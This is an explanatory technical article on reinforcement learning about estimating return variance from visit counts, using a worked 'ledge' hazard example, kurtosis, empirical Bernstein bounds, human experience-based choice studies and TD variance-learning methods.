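# Learning the uncertainty of action values from visit counts, and what goes wrong when visits are few

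## What are action values, outcome variance and visit counts?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new situation and returns a number called the reward. The agent then adjusts its later choices to collect more reward over time. Most agents estimate how well each action turns out on average. Some also estimate how widely its outcomes vary, and use this estimate to avoid actions that usually go well but occasionally go very badly. That estimate comes from the agent's own experience, so an action it has rarely tried may look much safer than it is.

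### Decision processes, returns and action values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. A state and an action in that state form a state-action pair, or "pair" for short.

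The agent's aim is a large return, the discounted sum of rewards that follows an action:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

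The return is a random quantity, because the same action in the same state can lead to different places and different rewards. Its average is the action value:

Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]

The value of an action a in state s is the expected return from taking a and then following the policy π. Following a different policy afterwards can give the same action a different value.

As a running example, suppose an agent must choose between two actions. The "ledge" action gives a reward of +10 with probability 0.95 and −40, for a fall, with probability 0.05. The safe action always gives 6. The episode ends after either action, so the return equals the reward. The ledge has an action value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5, so an agent that compares averages will choose it. Over many tries, that agent collects more reward than it would from the safe action, but it falls about once in twenty tries. Clements,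 Van Delft and colleagues (2020) tested their agents on a similar problem in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their small grid, a route along a cliff has an expected return of 4.8, a detour returns exactly 4, and wind knocks an agent off the ledge with probability 5%.

### How an agent learns a value

The agent does not know the probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. It has only the outcomes of its own attempts, and the number of those attempts is the visit count n: how many times it has taken a given action in a given state. The simplest estimate of the action value is the average of the n returns, a method that goes by the name of Monte Carlo estimation. The agent need not store the returns, since after each new one the update

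Q ← Q + (1/n)(G − Q)

reproduces the running average exactly. The fraction 1/n is the step size. Many agents use a fixed step size instead, say 0.1, and then recent outcomes weigh more than old ones. From an estimate of 7.5, a good crossing lifts the ledge to 7.75 and a fall drops it to 2.75.

Monte Carlo estimation has to wait for the end of the episode, and each return carries the noise of every step along the way. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Murphy presents as the more efficient alternative, updates after a single transition. It computes the TD error

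δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and moves the estimate by a fraction α of it, the step size again: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ. The target r + γQ(s′, a′) contains the agent's own estimate for the next pair. This is bootstrapping, which has nothing to do with the statistical resampling method of the same name.

Bootstrapping reduces the amount of data an agent needs, but it also passes errors back to the values of earlier actions. For example, if a path gives a reward of −1 and leads to the fork, where the agent then takes the ledge, the path's true value is 6.5 with γ = 1. If the agent has never fallen, its estimate for the ledge is 10, so its estimate for the path moves towards 9 and stays wrong until the estimate for the ledge decreases.

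### Two variances

The return variance measures how far single outcomes scatter around their average:

Var(G | s, a) = E[(G − Q(s, a))²]

For the ledge, the variance is 0.95 × 2.5² + 0.05 × 47.5² = 118.75, and the standard deviation is 10.9. The fall occurs 5% of the time but contributes 112.8 of the 118.75, or 95% of the variance. An agent whose record happens to contain no falls is therefore missing nearly all the information about the spread.

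More data will not make the ledge less variable. Uncertainty due to randomness in the environment is called aleatoric. *Value Flows* (2025) measures it by the variance of the return, as do the sections below. The agent's policy can also add to this variance. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists random rewards, random transitions and the randomness of the policy itself as sources, so an agent that still experiments in later states increases the return variance of its current action.

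The value-estimate variance is a different quantity. Let many copies of the agent each try the ledge n times and average their results. The averages will disagree, and the variance among them is the value-estimate variance. If the outcomes are independent, the sum of n returns has n times the variance of one, and division by n cuts that by n², which leaves

Var(Q̂) = Var(G | s, a) / n

where Q̂ is the estimate. This is epistemic uncertainty, due to the agent's lack of data, and it shrinks with every visit. For the ledge:

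| Visits n | Return variance | Value-estimate variance | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118.75 | 118.75 | 10.9 |
| 25 | 118.75 | 4.75 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 118.75 | 1.19 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 118.75 | 0.012 | 0.1 |

The average outcomes of the ledge and the safe action differ by 1.5. The standard error drops below that gap only at the 53rd visit, so it takes dozens of visits just to tell which action is better on average.

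O'Donoghue (2018) makes the same point with a biased coin in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*. After enough flips, an observer knows the probability of heads almost exactly, but the next flip is still as random as the first. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, use the example of a car that reaches slightly different speeds when the driver presses the accelerator twice with the same force. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty. An engineer who knows only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg has epistemic uncertainty about its weight, which a better scale would reduce.

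Both variances contribute to the error in predicting a single outcome. If an agent uses its average of n past returns to predict the next one, the expected squared error is Var(G) + Var(G)/n. For the ledge, this is 237.5 after one visit and falls towards 118.75 as visits increase. Clements and colleagues prove a similar sum for a neural network's estimates, in which the total goes from entirely epistemic with no data to entirely aleatoric with unlimited data.

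Much of the literature defines the epistemic part in Bayesian terms, as the variance of a probability distribution over possible action values given the data so far. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) uses this definition and adds that when an agent learns from TD targets, the uncertainty of the targets must also be included. Uncertainty defined in Bayesian terms still depends on n. A lemma in *EUBRL* (2025), a paper on a Bayesian exploration method, shows that uncertainty about where an action leads, measured as a variance, falls at least as fast as 1/n and no faster than 1/n², up to constants. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) tests the relationship empirically with an agent that acted at random for 100 episodes in a 30 × 30 grid called Deep Sea. The standard deviation of its estimated action values roughly decreased with visits and was by far the largest in places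 it had never visited.

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, make this a requirement: an agent should become more epistemically confident in an environment the longer it trains there. Not every estimator in use satisfies this, so each method should be checked. The requirement makes no sense for the return variance, because an estimate of that should settle at the true value. For the ledge, this usually means the estimate has to go up.

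### The risk penalty

An agent can use the return variance to act cautiously by means of a risk penalty, an amount that it subtracts from the estimated value of an action in proportion to the estimated standard deviation:

score = Q(s, a) − λ × standard deviation

Clements and colleagues set λ = 0.5. With the true figures, the ledge then scores 7.5 − 5.45 = 2.05 and the safe action scores 6, so the agent takes the safe action. Any λ above about 0.14 gives the same result. The agent gives up an average of 1.5 per decision in exchange for never falling. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) uses the same approach in a task with a puddle where outcomes are highly variable. Agents with a variance penalty steer around the puddle, while an agent without one walks through it. The penalized agents have 40–50% less return variance and about the same mean return.

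The standard deviation is a crude measure of danger because it treats unusually good outcomes the same as unusually bad ones. Consider an action that returns 5 with probability 0.95 and 55 with probability 0.05. It has the same mean and variance as the ledge, so it also scores 2.05. An agent that penalises standard deviation would therefore reject it for the safe 6, even though its worst outcome is only 1 lower. This excess caution is tolerable when the aim is to avoid hazards, provided that the agent has the right standard deviation.

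Value-estimate variance, by contrast, usually counts in favour of an action. To learn, an agent should try actions whose value it does not yet know, so O'Donoghue's exploration method makes the agent favour epistemic uncertainty. Charpentier and colleagues likewise describe regions of high epistemic uncertainty as promising to explore, and regions of high aleatoric uncertainty as uninformative or dangerous. An agent that confuses the two may avoid an action only because it is new, or keep returning to a dangerous one because its outcomes continue to vary.

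### What the visit count contributes

These calculations use the visit count n in two ways. First, they divide by n to account for uncertainty about the mean. Some methods rely almost entirely on the count to measure this uncertainty. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) describes an agent with several value estimators whose disagreement was meant to indicate uncertainty. The estimators agreed almost perfectly (the variance between them was near 10⁻⁷), so the agent's exploration reward relies instead on a count-based term that decays as 1/n for large counts.

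The count is also the sample size behind the variance estimate. The agent has to compute the return variance from the same n outcomes,

S² = Σ(Gᵢ − Q̂)² / (n − 1)

and this number has an error of its own. Badings and colleagues speak of mixed uncertainty in such cases, epistemic uncertainty about the aleatoric probabilities. On the ledge it is easy to see what that means. Write p for the probability of a fall. The action value is 10 − 50p and the return variance is 2,500p(1 − p), so whatever the agent does not know about p it does not know about the variance either.

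Now consider an agent that has crossed the ledge ten times without falling, as happens to about 60% of agents. Its average is 10 and its sample variance is 0, so the risk penalty is 0, the ledge scores 10 against 6, and the agent takes it. The true variance of the value estimate after ten visits is 118.75/10, or about 11.9, but the agent can only divide its sample variance by ten, which also gives 0. A Bayesian agent with a sensible prior would keep some uncertainty, but the formula in *EUBRL* shows the same tendency, because uncertainty about the transitions falls at the faster rate of 1/n² when the outcomes are all identical.

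### Convergence and harm

Whether learned variance can protect an agent therefore depends partly on whether the estimate converges to the true return variance as the agent gathers experience. For the ledge alone, it does converge if outcomes are independent and the agent keeps crossing. Convergence is less obvious when the agent learns from its own predictions, and when its choices determine which visit counts grow.

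The other part is whether the estimate becomes good enough in time to prevent harm. Convergence describes the estimate only in the limit of many visits, and the harm may come earlier. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the ledge learns of the danger only when it first falls, which happens on average at the 20th crossing. In the grid of Clements and colleagues, a fall only restarts the environment, so the agent can learn this way without lasting harm. If the loss is irreversible, the estimate has to be right before the first fall, when the agent has recorded only tens.

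## How many visits does a variance estimate need when outcomes are independent?

The easiest case is a single state-action pair, such as the ledge, whose outcomes are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The question is how close the sample variance S² of n returns comes to the true return variance, which is 118.75 for the ledge.

S² can also be computed by halving the squared difference between each pair of outcomes and averaging the results over all pairs. *A few properties of sample variance* (Benhamou, 2018) proves that this equals the usual formula. On the ledge, two good crossings or two falls contribute 0, while a crossing and a fall contribute 50²/2 = 1,250. If an agent has never fallen, all its pairs contribute 0, so S² is 0.

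If the outcomes are independent, S² is unbiased, meaning its average over many agents equals the true variance. This fails when each outcome resembles the one before. Benhamou analyzes such a process. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive outcomes, S² computed from ten outcomes is on average about a fifth too low.

S² is also consistent, meaning it converges to the true variance as n grows. *On the limiting distribution of sample central moments* (2018) derives this from the strong law of large numbers, requiring only that the true variance is finite. Consistency alone does not determine how fast S² converges.

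### Kurtosis and the standard error

The speed depends on the kurtosis of the outcomes, written κ. To compute it, express each outcome as a distance from the mean in standard deviations, raise that distance to the fourth power, and take the average:

κ = E[(G − Q)⁴] / Var(G)²

On the ledge, a good crossing lies 0.23 standard deviations above the mean and a fall lies 4.36 below it. The fourth powers of these distances are 0.003 and 361, so κ = 0.95 × 0.003 + 0.05 × 361 ≈ 18.05, nearly all of it from the fall. Any normal distribution has κ = 3.

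Kurtosis matters because the sample variance is, nearly enough, an average of n squared distances. Measured in units of the true variance, a squared distance has mean 1 and variance κ − 1. Averaging n of them divides that variance by n, so the standard error of S², as a fraction of the true variance, is about

√((κ − 1)/n)

Benhamou gives the exact variance of S², which adds only a term 2/(n(n − 1)) under the square root. For normal outcomes, the error is 14% at n = 100 and falls to 10% at about 200 visits. For the ledge, the error is 41% at n = 100 and falls to 10% at about 1,700 visits.

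The lowest possible kurtosis is 1, and *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* points out that two equally likely outcomes produce it. Suppose an action returns +10 or −40 with equal probability. Its variance is 625, more than five times that of the ledge, yet an agent learns this variance far more quickly because every outcome lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean. A variance is therefore hard to estimate when it comes from a few rare outcomes, not when it is merely large.

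### Ten crossings of the ledge

With only ten visits, the standard error for the ledge is 131% of the true variance. Even that figure gives the wrong picture, since it suggests estimates scattered around 118.75. In fact only a few values are possible:

| Falls in ten crossings | Probability | Average return | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 5 | 250 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0 | 444 |
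| 3 or more | 0.01 | −5 or less | 583 or more |

The estimates average 118.75, the true variance, but no agent gets an estimate near that value. Most get 0, and the rest get at least twice the true variance. Slightly better estimators exist. One, credited to Kourouklis in the 2018 paper on central moments, has a smaller mean squared error than S² for every distribution with a finite fourth moment. At n = 10 it multiplies S² by 90/92, so an estimate of 0 stays at 0.

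On the ledge, the number of falls determines both the average return and the variance estimate. When the visits include no falls, the errors in both raise the ledge's score. Benhamou proves that the sample mean and the sample variance are independent only if the outcomes follow a normal distribution.

After ten crossings, the risk penalty cannot change the agent's choice between the ledge and the safe 6. An agent that has never fallen has no penalty, so it takes the ledge. An agent that has fallen at least once has an average of 5 or lower, so it would take the safe action even without a penalty. The variance estimate begins to matter at the 13th crossing, when an agent with one fall has an average just above 6 and only the penalty keeps it off the ledge.

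An agent needs 59 crossings to have more than a 95% chance of seeing a fall, since the chance of seeing none in n crossings is 0.95ⁿ. A good estimate of the variance takes many more. Even after 100 crossings, about one agent in eight has fallen at most twice, and its estimated variance is at most 49.5, less than half the true value.

### The number of hazards seen

The same calculation works for any hazard of this simple kind. Let an action go well with probability 1 − p and cost L more with probability p. Then the return variance is L²p(1 − p), and

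κ − 1 = (1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p))

For small p this is close to 1/p, so the relative error of the estimated variance is about

1/√(np)

The product np is the number of hazards the agent can expect to meet in n visits. The error falls to 50% after about 4 hazards, 20% after about 25, and 10% after about 100. One can't tell much about accuracy from the visit count without also knowing p.

| Probability of the hazard | Visits for a 95% chance of seeing one | Visits for a 10% error | Hazards expected by then |
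|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 1,700 | 85 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 9,700 | 97 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 99,700 | 100 |

The number of visits needed does not depend on L, the size of the loss. A loss a thousand times larger is no easier to discover or to measure to the same relative precision. If the hazard destroys the agent, the last column describes something that cannot happen.

A designer could program the agent to distrust a variance estimate of exactly 0, but such a clear warning is rare with real outcomes. Suppose that every outcome on the ledge also carries independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The true variance is now 122.75. About 13% of agents cross 40 times without a fall, and they estimate a variance of about 4. The standard error formula for normal outcomes, which fits everything these agents have seen, gives an error of 23%. Yet their estimate is too low by a factor of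 30, and nothing in their data indicates that a fall is possible.

### Heavy tails and infinite variance

The ledge has one bad outcome of fixed size, but in other problems losses have no upper limit and larger ones are just rarer. Suppose the probability of a loss greater than x falls off as 1/x³. The variance is then finite, so S² still converges, but the fourth moment is infinite and the formula with κ no longer applies. The typical error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes eight times as many visits instead of the usual four times.

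If the probability falls off more slowly, as 1/x^1.5, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The sample variance S² is finite after any number of visits, but in the long run it grows without limit, here roughly as the cube root of n. It declines slowly between large losses and jumps at each new record, so an agent that checks it between jumps could easily treat it as settled.

When rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, the return is also bounded, so infinite variance cannot occur. But a very rare and very large loss gives a finite kurtosis so high that, over any number of visits the agent will ever make, the estimate behaves much as it would with infinite variance.

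Statisticians have methods for heavy tails, but these require knowledge that the agent lacks. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (2010) proposes replacing the usual variance estimate with one that requires a finite fourth moment and a known upper bound on the kurtosis. For an action like the ledge, an upper bound of 18 on the kurtosis amounts to knowing that the rarer outcome occurs at least 5% of the time, which is most of what the agent would use the variance estimate to learn.

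### Bounds for a finite number of visits

A standard error describes typical behaviour. For safety, one would prefer a guarantee that holds at a given n, and such guarantees exist when outcomes have a known range. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the true standard deviation σ satisfies

σ ≤ S + R √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1))

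where R is the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes. They state the result for outcomes between 0 and 1, and other ranges follow by rescaling. For the ledge, R = 50. With δ = 0.05, an agent that has never fallen gets these upper bounds, while the true value is 10.9:

| Crossings, no falls | Chance of this record | Upper bound on σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 40.8 |
| 25 | 28% | 25.0 |
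| 59 | 5% | 16.1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 12.3 |

No distribution between −40 and +10 has a standard deviation above 25, so for the first 24 crossings the bound adds nothing to what the range already implies. That is correct for an agent with so little data, and much better than an estimate of 0. But the bound does not help the agent choose, because the safe action also has a sample variance of 0. If the agent assumes the same range for both actions, each has a bound of 40.8 after ten tries. Subtracting the same penalty from both leaves the ledge ranked higher, since its average is 10 and the safe action's is 6.

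The ledge has exact probabilities, so we can check how tight the guarantee is. Another inequality in the same paper bounds the probability that S² falls short of the true variance by a given amount. For a sample variance of 0 after 59 crossings, the bound is 25%, while the exact probability is just under 5%. For a rare hazard, the bound is about e^(−np/2) and the exact probability is about e^(−np). The bound is loose, but like the exact probability it depends on np, the expected number of hazards. Bounding the probability of the hazard directly makes better use of a record without falls, as a later section explains.

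Maurer and Pontil use their result to prove an "empirical Bernstein" bound for the mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample mean overstates the true mean by no more than

√(2S² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7R ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The first term is a multiple of the estimated standard error. The second remains when S² = 0, so it protects an agent that has seen no variation. After ten crossings without a fall, the second term is 47.8, so the agent can conclude only that the ledge's value exceeds −37.8. After 1,000 crossings with the usual share of falls, the two terms sum to about 1.4, which is just small enough to establish that the ledge is better on average than the safe 6.

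The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) remarks that replacing the true variance with its estimate widens this bound relatively little. That holds for the ledge at 1,000 visits, where the corresponding bound with a known variance gives a margin of 0.9. But at ten visits, knowing the variance would reduce the margin from 47.8 to 13.4.

The paper also proposes a selection rule, sample variance penalization, that looks like the risk penalty. It adds λ√(S²/n) to each candidate's average loss and picks the candidate with the lowest total. Dividing by n makes this a penalty on the value-estimate variance, so it disappears as data accumulate. An agent using it would avoid the ledge for a while after a fall but eventually cross it regularly.

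*Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2025) replaces a worst-case step in the older proof with an estimate of how much the squared distances vary. Its intervals were considerably narrower in simulations with three smooth distributions, none of which contains a rare large loss. When n is large, its formulas imply an interval about eight times narrower for a uniform distribution but only 2.2 times narrower for the ledge, and the ledge's factor approaches 2 as the hazard becomes rarer. The improvement is therefore smallest for rare hazards, where an agent concerned with hazards would most want it, and it still appears only with many visits.

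Their results also suit a learning agent because they require only that the mean and variance of the next outcome, given the past, stay constant, so outcomes need not be independent. Some of the intervals hold at every n simultaneously, so they remain valid when the agent uses its results to decide whether to continue. An ordinary interval for a fixed n loses its guarantee if the agent stops after a fall.

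### Small samples in human decisions

The same arithmetic applies to people who learn from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students problems with two options each. Half read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two buttons and could sample outcomes from either for as long as they liked before making one choice for real money.

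One of the problems resembles the ledge. Participants chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, and the gamble was slightly worse on average. Of those who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled. The samples they happened to draw made a large difference. All 12 participants who saw the large loss less than 10% of the time took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least 10% of the time.

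In this pattern, which psychologists call the underweighting of rare events, people choose as if a rare outcome were less likely than it is. Much of it happens because they sample so little. Across the six problems, the median was 15 draws, about seven per option, and 78% of the participants saw the rare outcome less often than expected. In a problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 out of 25 never saw the 32. Hertwig and colleagues treat underestimating an option's variance as equivalent to underweighting its rare outcome.

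Researchers have disputed whether small samples are the whole explanation. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, recount Fox and Hadar's argument that the effect is a sampling error and needs no special psychology. The largest body of evidence partly supports this argument. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, examined more than 70,000 choices and found that reliance on small samples was the largest cause of the gap between described and experienced risks. But a gap remained when they practically eliminated sampling error.

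The part due to sampling error also applies to a reinforcement-learning agent, because it needs no assumption about how the learner thinks. A reanalysis of the same data, *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, reports 1,065,753 draws made before 40,081 choices, or about 13 per option. A person or program that crosses the ledge 13 times has a 51% chance of never falling.

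Recency also reduces the influence of rare events. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a participant's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Even a person who has seen the rare loss often enough will tend to neglect it, because it is seldom among the latest outcomes.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found an extreme form of this in two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models chose 100 times between a certain 0 and a gamble that paid 1 with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise, which is a loss on average. They saw the results of both options after every choice, so they could expect about ten large losses. They still took the gamble in 74–90% of trials, compared with 71% for people. They mostly avoided it immediately after a loss, but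 this effect had almost vanished one trial later.

A reinforcement-learning agent with a fixed step size has a similar weakness. If it updates its variance estimate with a step size of 0.1, a fall has less than a tenth of its initial weight after 22 more crossings. Even after many crossings, the estimate is only as precise as an average of 19 independent outcomes, so its error on the ledge stays at about 95% of the true variance.

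## Does a variance estimate still converge when the agent learns from its own predictions?

The calculations so far apply to an action that ends the episode and has independent outcomes. Most actions lead to further states, and an agent can learn the variance of their returns by bootstrapping, just as it learns their values. Under certain conditions the estimate converges to the true variance. But it depends on the learned action values, so any error in those values also affects the variance estimate.

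### The second-moment method

The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. An agent that already learns the average return Q therefore needs only one more number per pair, the average squared return, or second moment M:

Var(G | s, a) = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

The return is G = r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next pair. Squaring this gives r² + 2γrG′ + γ²G′². By the Markov property, G′ depends on the past only through the next pair, so we can replace it in the middle term by its average:

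M(s, a) = E[r² + 2γr Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′)]

Sobel derived this recursion in 1982 for discounted problems that never end. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, extended it to episodes and turned it into learning algorithms. They worked with states, but the version for pairs has the same form. After each transition, the agent moves M towards a target, just as it does for Q:

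M(s, a) ← M(s, a) + α[r² + 2γr Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′) − M(s, a)]

Their other algorithm uses least squares and has no step size. If the agent keeps a separate table entry for each pair, this amounts to counting where each pair has led and solving Sobel's equations as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. Their later paper, *Learning the Variance of the Reward-To-Go* (2016), priced stock options and found that least squares needed far fewer samples than Monte Carlo estimation.

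Such savings come from sharing experience across paths. Suppose ten different paths lead to the fork, and the agent has walked each of them ten times and always crossed the ledge. With Monte Carlo, each path has only its own ten returns, so about six of the ten paths will have no fall on record. With bootstrapping, all ten paths use what the agent learned from 100 crossings, and the chance that those include no fall is only 0.6%. The accuracy of a path's variance estimate then depends mostly on the visit count of the ledge.

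### The direct method

Sherstan, Ashley and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Direct and Indirect Temporal-Difference Methods for Estimating the Variance*, skip the second moment. Their starting point is that the gap between the return and its average splits into two parts:

G − Q(s, a) = δ + γ(G′ − Q(s′, a′))

Here δ is the TD error computed with the true action values. When we square both sides and average, the cross term vanishes, because G′ equals Q(s′, a′) on average whatever δ was. That leaves

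Var(G | s, a) = E[δ² + γ² Var(G′ | s′, a′)]

This has the same form as the equation for ordinary action values, with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of the discount factor. So the agent can run a second TD learner next to the first. Writing V for its variance estimate, the update is

V(s, a) ← V(s, a) + α[δ² + γ² V(s′, a′) − V(s, a)]

In practice, the agent computes δ from its estimated values. Sherstan and colleagues acknowledge that Sato and colleagues used the simplest form of this algorithm in 2001.

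An earlier preprint, *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018), gives the discount as γ²λ². Here λ is a setting of TD learning, not the weight of the risk penalty. It defines the λ-return, which gives weight 1 − λ to the agent's estimate for the next pair and weight λ to what actually follows. With λ = 1, this is the ordinary return. With a smaller λ, the λ-return is partly the agent's own prediction, so its variance leaves out some of the danger. For the path that leads to the ledge, with γ = 1, the variance is 118.75 when λ = 1, 96.2 when λ = 0.9, and 0 when λ = 0. To account for hazards, an agent should therefore use λ = 1, as the formulas above do.

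### One transition

Suppose the agent's estimates for the ledge are exactly right: Q = 7.5, M = 175 and V = 118.75. Its estimates for the path all start at 0. It walks the path for the first time, gets the reward of −1, and chooses the ledge at the fork. With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the updates for the path are:

| Estimate for the path | Target | New estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
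| Action value Q | −1 + 7.5 = 6.5 | 0.65 | 6.5 |
| Second moment M | 1 − 15 + 175 = 161 | 16.1 | 161 |
| Variance as M − Q² | none | 16.1 − 0.42 = 15.7 | 118.75 |
| Variance by the direct method | 6.5² + 118.75 = 161 | 16.1 | 118.75 |

The target for M is correct straight away because it uses only the reward and the estimates for the ledge. The direct target is too high by 42.25, the square of the error in the path's own estimated value. This excess shrinks as the estimate becomes more accurate, and falls to 0.6 by the 21st walk.

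A first fall takes time to affect the estimates for earlier steps. An agent that has never fallen might have settled on values of 10 for the ledge and 9 for the path, with a variance of 0 for both. When it falls, the direct method raises the ledge's variance to 250. The path's variance stays at 0 until the agent walks the path again, and then it rises only to 27.5. On a longer route, the increase moves back one step per walk.

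### Conditions for convergence

Tamar and colleagues prove that the TD estimates of Q and M converge with probability 1 under a few conditions. The update for Q never uses M, so Q converges regardless of M, and M converges as Q does. The direct method has the same structure, with V in place of M. If the agent keeps one table entry per state-action pair, the estimates converge to the true values.

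The policy must stay fixed, because otherwise the return variance changes while the agent is learning it. Episodes must also eventually end under the policy, unless discounting keeps the return finite.

**The agent must visit every state-action pair infinitely often.** A pair's estimate changes only when the agent visits that pair. Tamar and colleagues point out that a state the policy never reaches doesn't matter for evaluating that policy, so the analysis can leave it out. But an agent deciding whether to try a new action needs estimates for exactly the pairs it has avoided, which a later section covers.

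**The step sizes must sum to infinity.** This lets the agent correct its initial guess, however wrong it was. Step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on sum to only about 0.64, so half of the initial guess would remain in the estimate even after infinitely many visits.

**The squares of the step sizes must have a finite sum.** This makes the noise from single outcomes die out. A constant step size of 0.1 doesn't meet this condition, which is why the agent in the previous section never got a precise estimate, however often it crossed. The step size 1/n meets both conditions, because its sum grows without limit while the sum of its squares is about 1.64.

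Even if the estimate converges, bootstrapping with a step size of 1/n can make convergence extremely slow, because the early targets contained the agent's poor early estimates and keep their full weight in the average. For example, suppose an action always gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state-action pair, with γ = 0.99, so the true value is 100. An agent that starts at 0 and uses 1/n has reached only about 13 after a million visits. A constant step size of 0.1 gets within 1% of the true value after about 4,600 visits, since this example has no noise to average out.

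### How an error in the mean enters the variance

In the direct method, the agent squares the distance between an outcome and its estimated value Q̂. If the estimate is wrong, the average squared distance for an action that ends the episode is

E[δ²] = Var(G | s, a) + (Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a))²

Suppose the agent's estimate of the ledge's value starts at 0. On the first crossing, the squared error is 100 if the agent gets across and 1,600 if it falls, an average of 175. Of this, 118.75 is the true variance, and the other 56.25 is the squared difference between the initial estimate and the true mean of 7.5. The agent counts both parts as variance because it can't separate them using the squared error alone.

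This can even make an agent that has never fallen look properly cautious, although it has learned nothing about falls. Suppose Q and V both start at 0 and the step size is 0.1. V rises to 27.7 by the seventh good crossing, then declines to 4.5 after 30 and towards 0 after that. With a risk penalty of half a standard deviation, the ledge scores below the safe route's 6 for the first 15 crossings and above it from the 16th. V only reflects the distance between the initial Q and the outcomes the agent has seen, so if Q had started at 10, V would have been 0 throughout.

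Value errors can also make the variance estimate too low. The ledge can be split into two steps, so that stepping out puts the agent either on the far side or in mid-air, and the reward of 10 or −40 comes one step later. If the agent's values are stuck at half their true size, at 5 for the far side, −20 for mid-air and 3.75 for stepping out, the direct method settles at 73.4 instead of the true variance of 118.75. The estimate is too low because each step captures only half of the difference between success and a fall, and the squares of two halves add up to less than the square of the whole.

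Sherstan and colleagues prove a limit on this damage. Suppose the value estimates have some fixed error and the variance learner has converged given those values. Write eₜ for the true value minus the estimated value t steps ahead. If some number ε satisfies both

(Q − Q̂)² ≤ ε and |E[γδ₀e₁ + γ³δ₁e₂ + …]| ≤ ε

then the variance estimate is within 3ε of the true variance. The second assumption is there because the errors of later pairs matter too. If the agent has the path's value exactly right at 6.5 but overestimates the ledge at 10, the path's variance settles at 131.25, which is 12.5 too high. The smallest ε that works here is 6.25, so the theorem allows an error of up to 18.75.

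The preprint's theorem was weaker. It limited only how far the variance estimate could deviate from its own recursion over a single step, and its second assumption covered only the first term of the sum. According to the published version, a reader found an error in the original proof.

A small ε is reassuring only when the agent has plenty of data. The theorem compares averages over the true probabilities, which include falls at their true rate of 5%. It doesn't cover the error from having seen too few outcomes. For an agent that has recorded no falls, that error is the full 118.75, much larger than the 12.5 from a bad value estimate.

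The second-moment method is more sensitive to such errors. If the ledge's value is stuck at 10, M still converges to 175, so the variance estimate is 175 − 100 = 75. The direct method gives 125, which is much closer to the true variance. The difference grows with the size of the returns. If we add 1,000 to both outcomes of the ledge and to the stuck estimate, the true variance and the direct result stay the same, but the second-moment method gives −4,925 because it subtracts one large squared term from another. Sherstan and colleagues mention a helicopter task with a penalty of a million for crashing, where they suspect that learning the second moment may be statistically infeasible.

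### A test on a short chain

To compare the two methods, Sherstan and colleagues used a chain of four states that the agent always walks from left to right. Each step gives a normally distributed reward with mean 1 and variance 1. All estimates started at 0, λ was 0.9, and the authors averaged the results of 30 runs for each of three pairs of step sizes:

| Step size for the value | Step size for the variance or second moment | Result |
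|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | Both methods behave alike |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | The direct method rises smoothly; the second-moment method first falls well below zero |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Both overshoot, the second-moment method by more |

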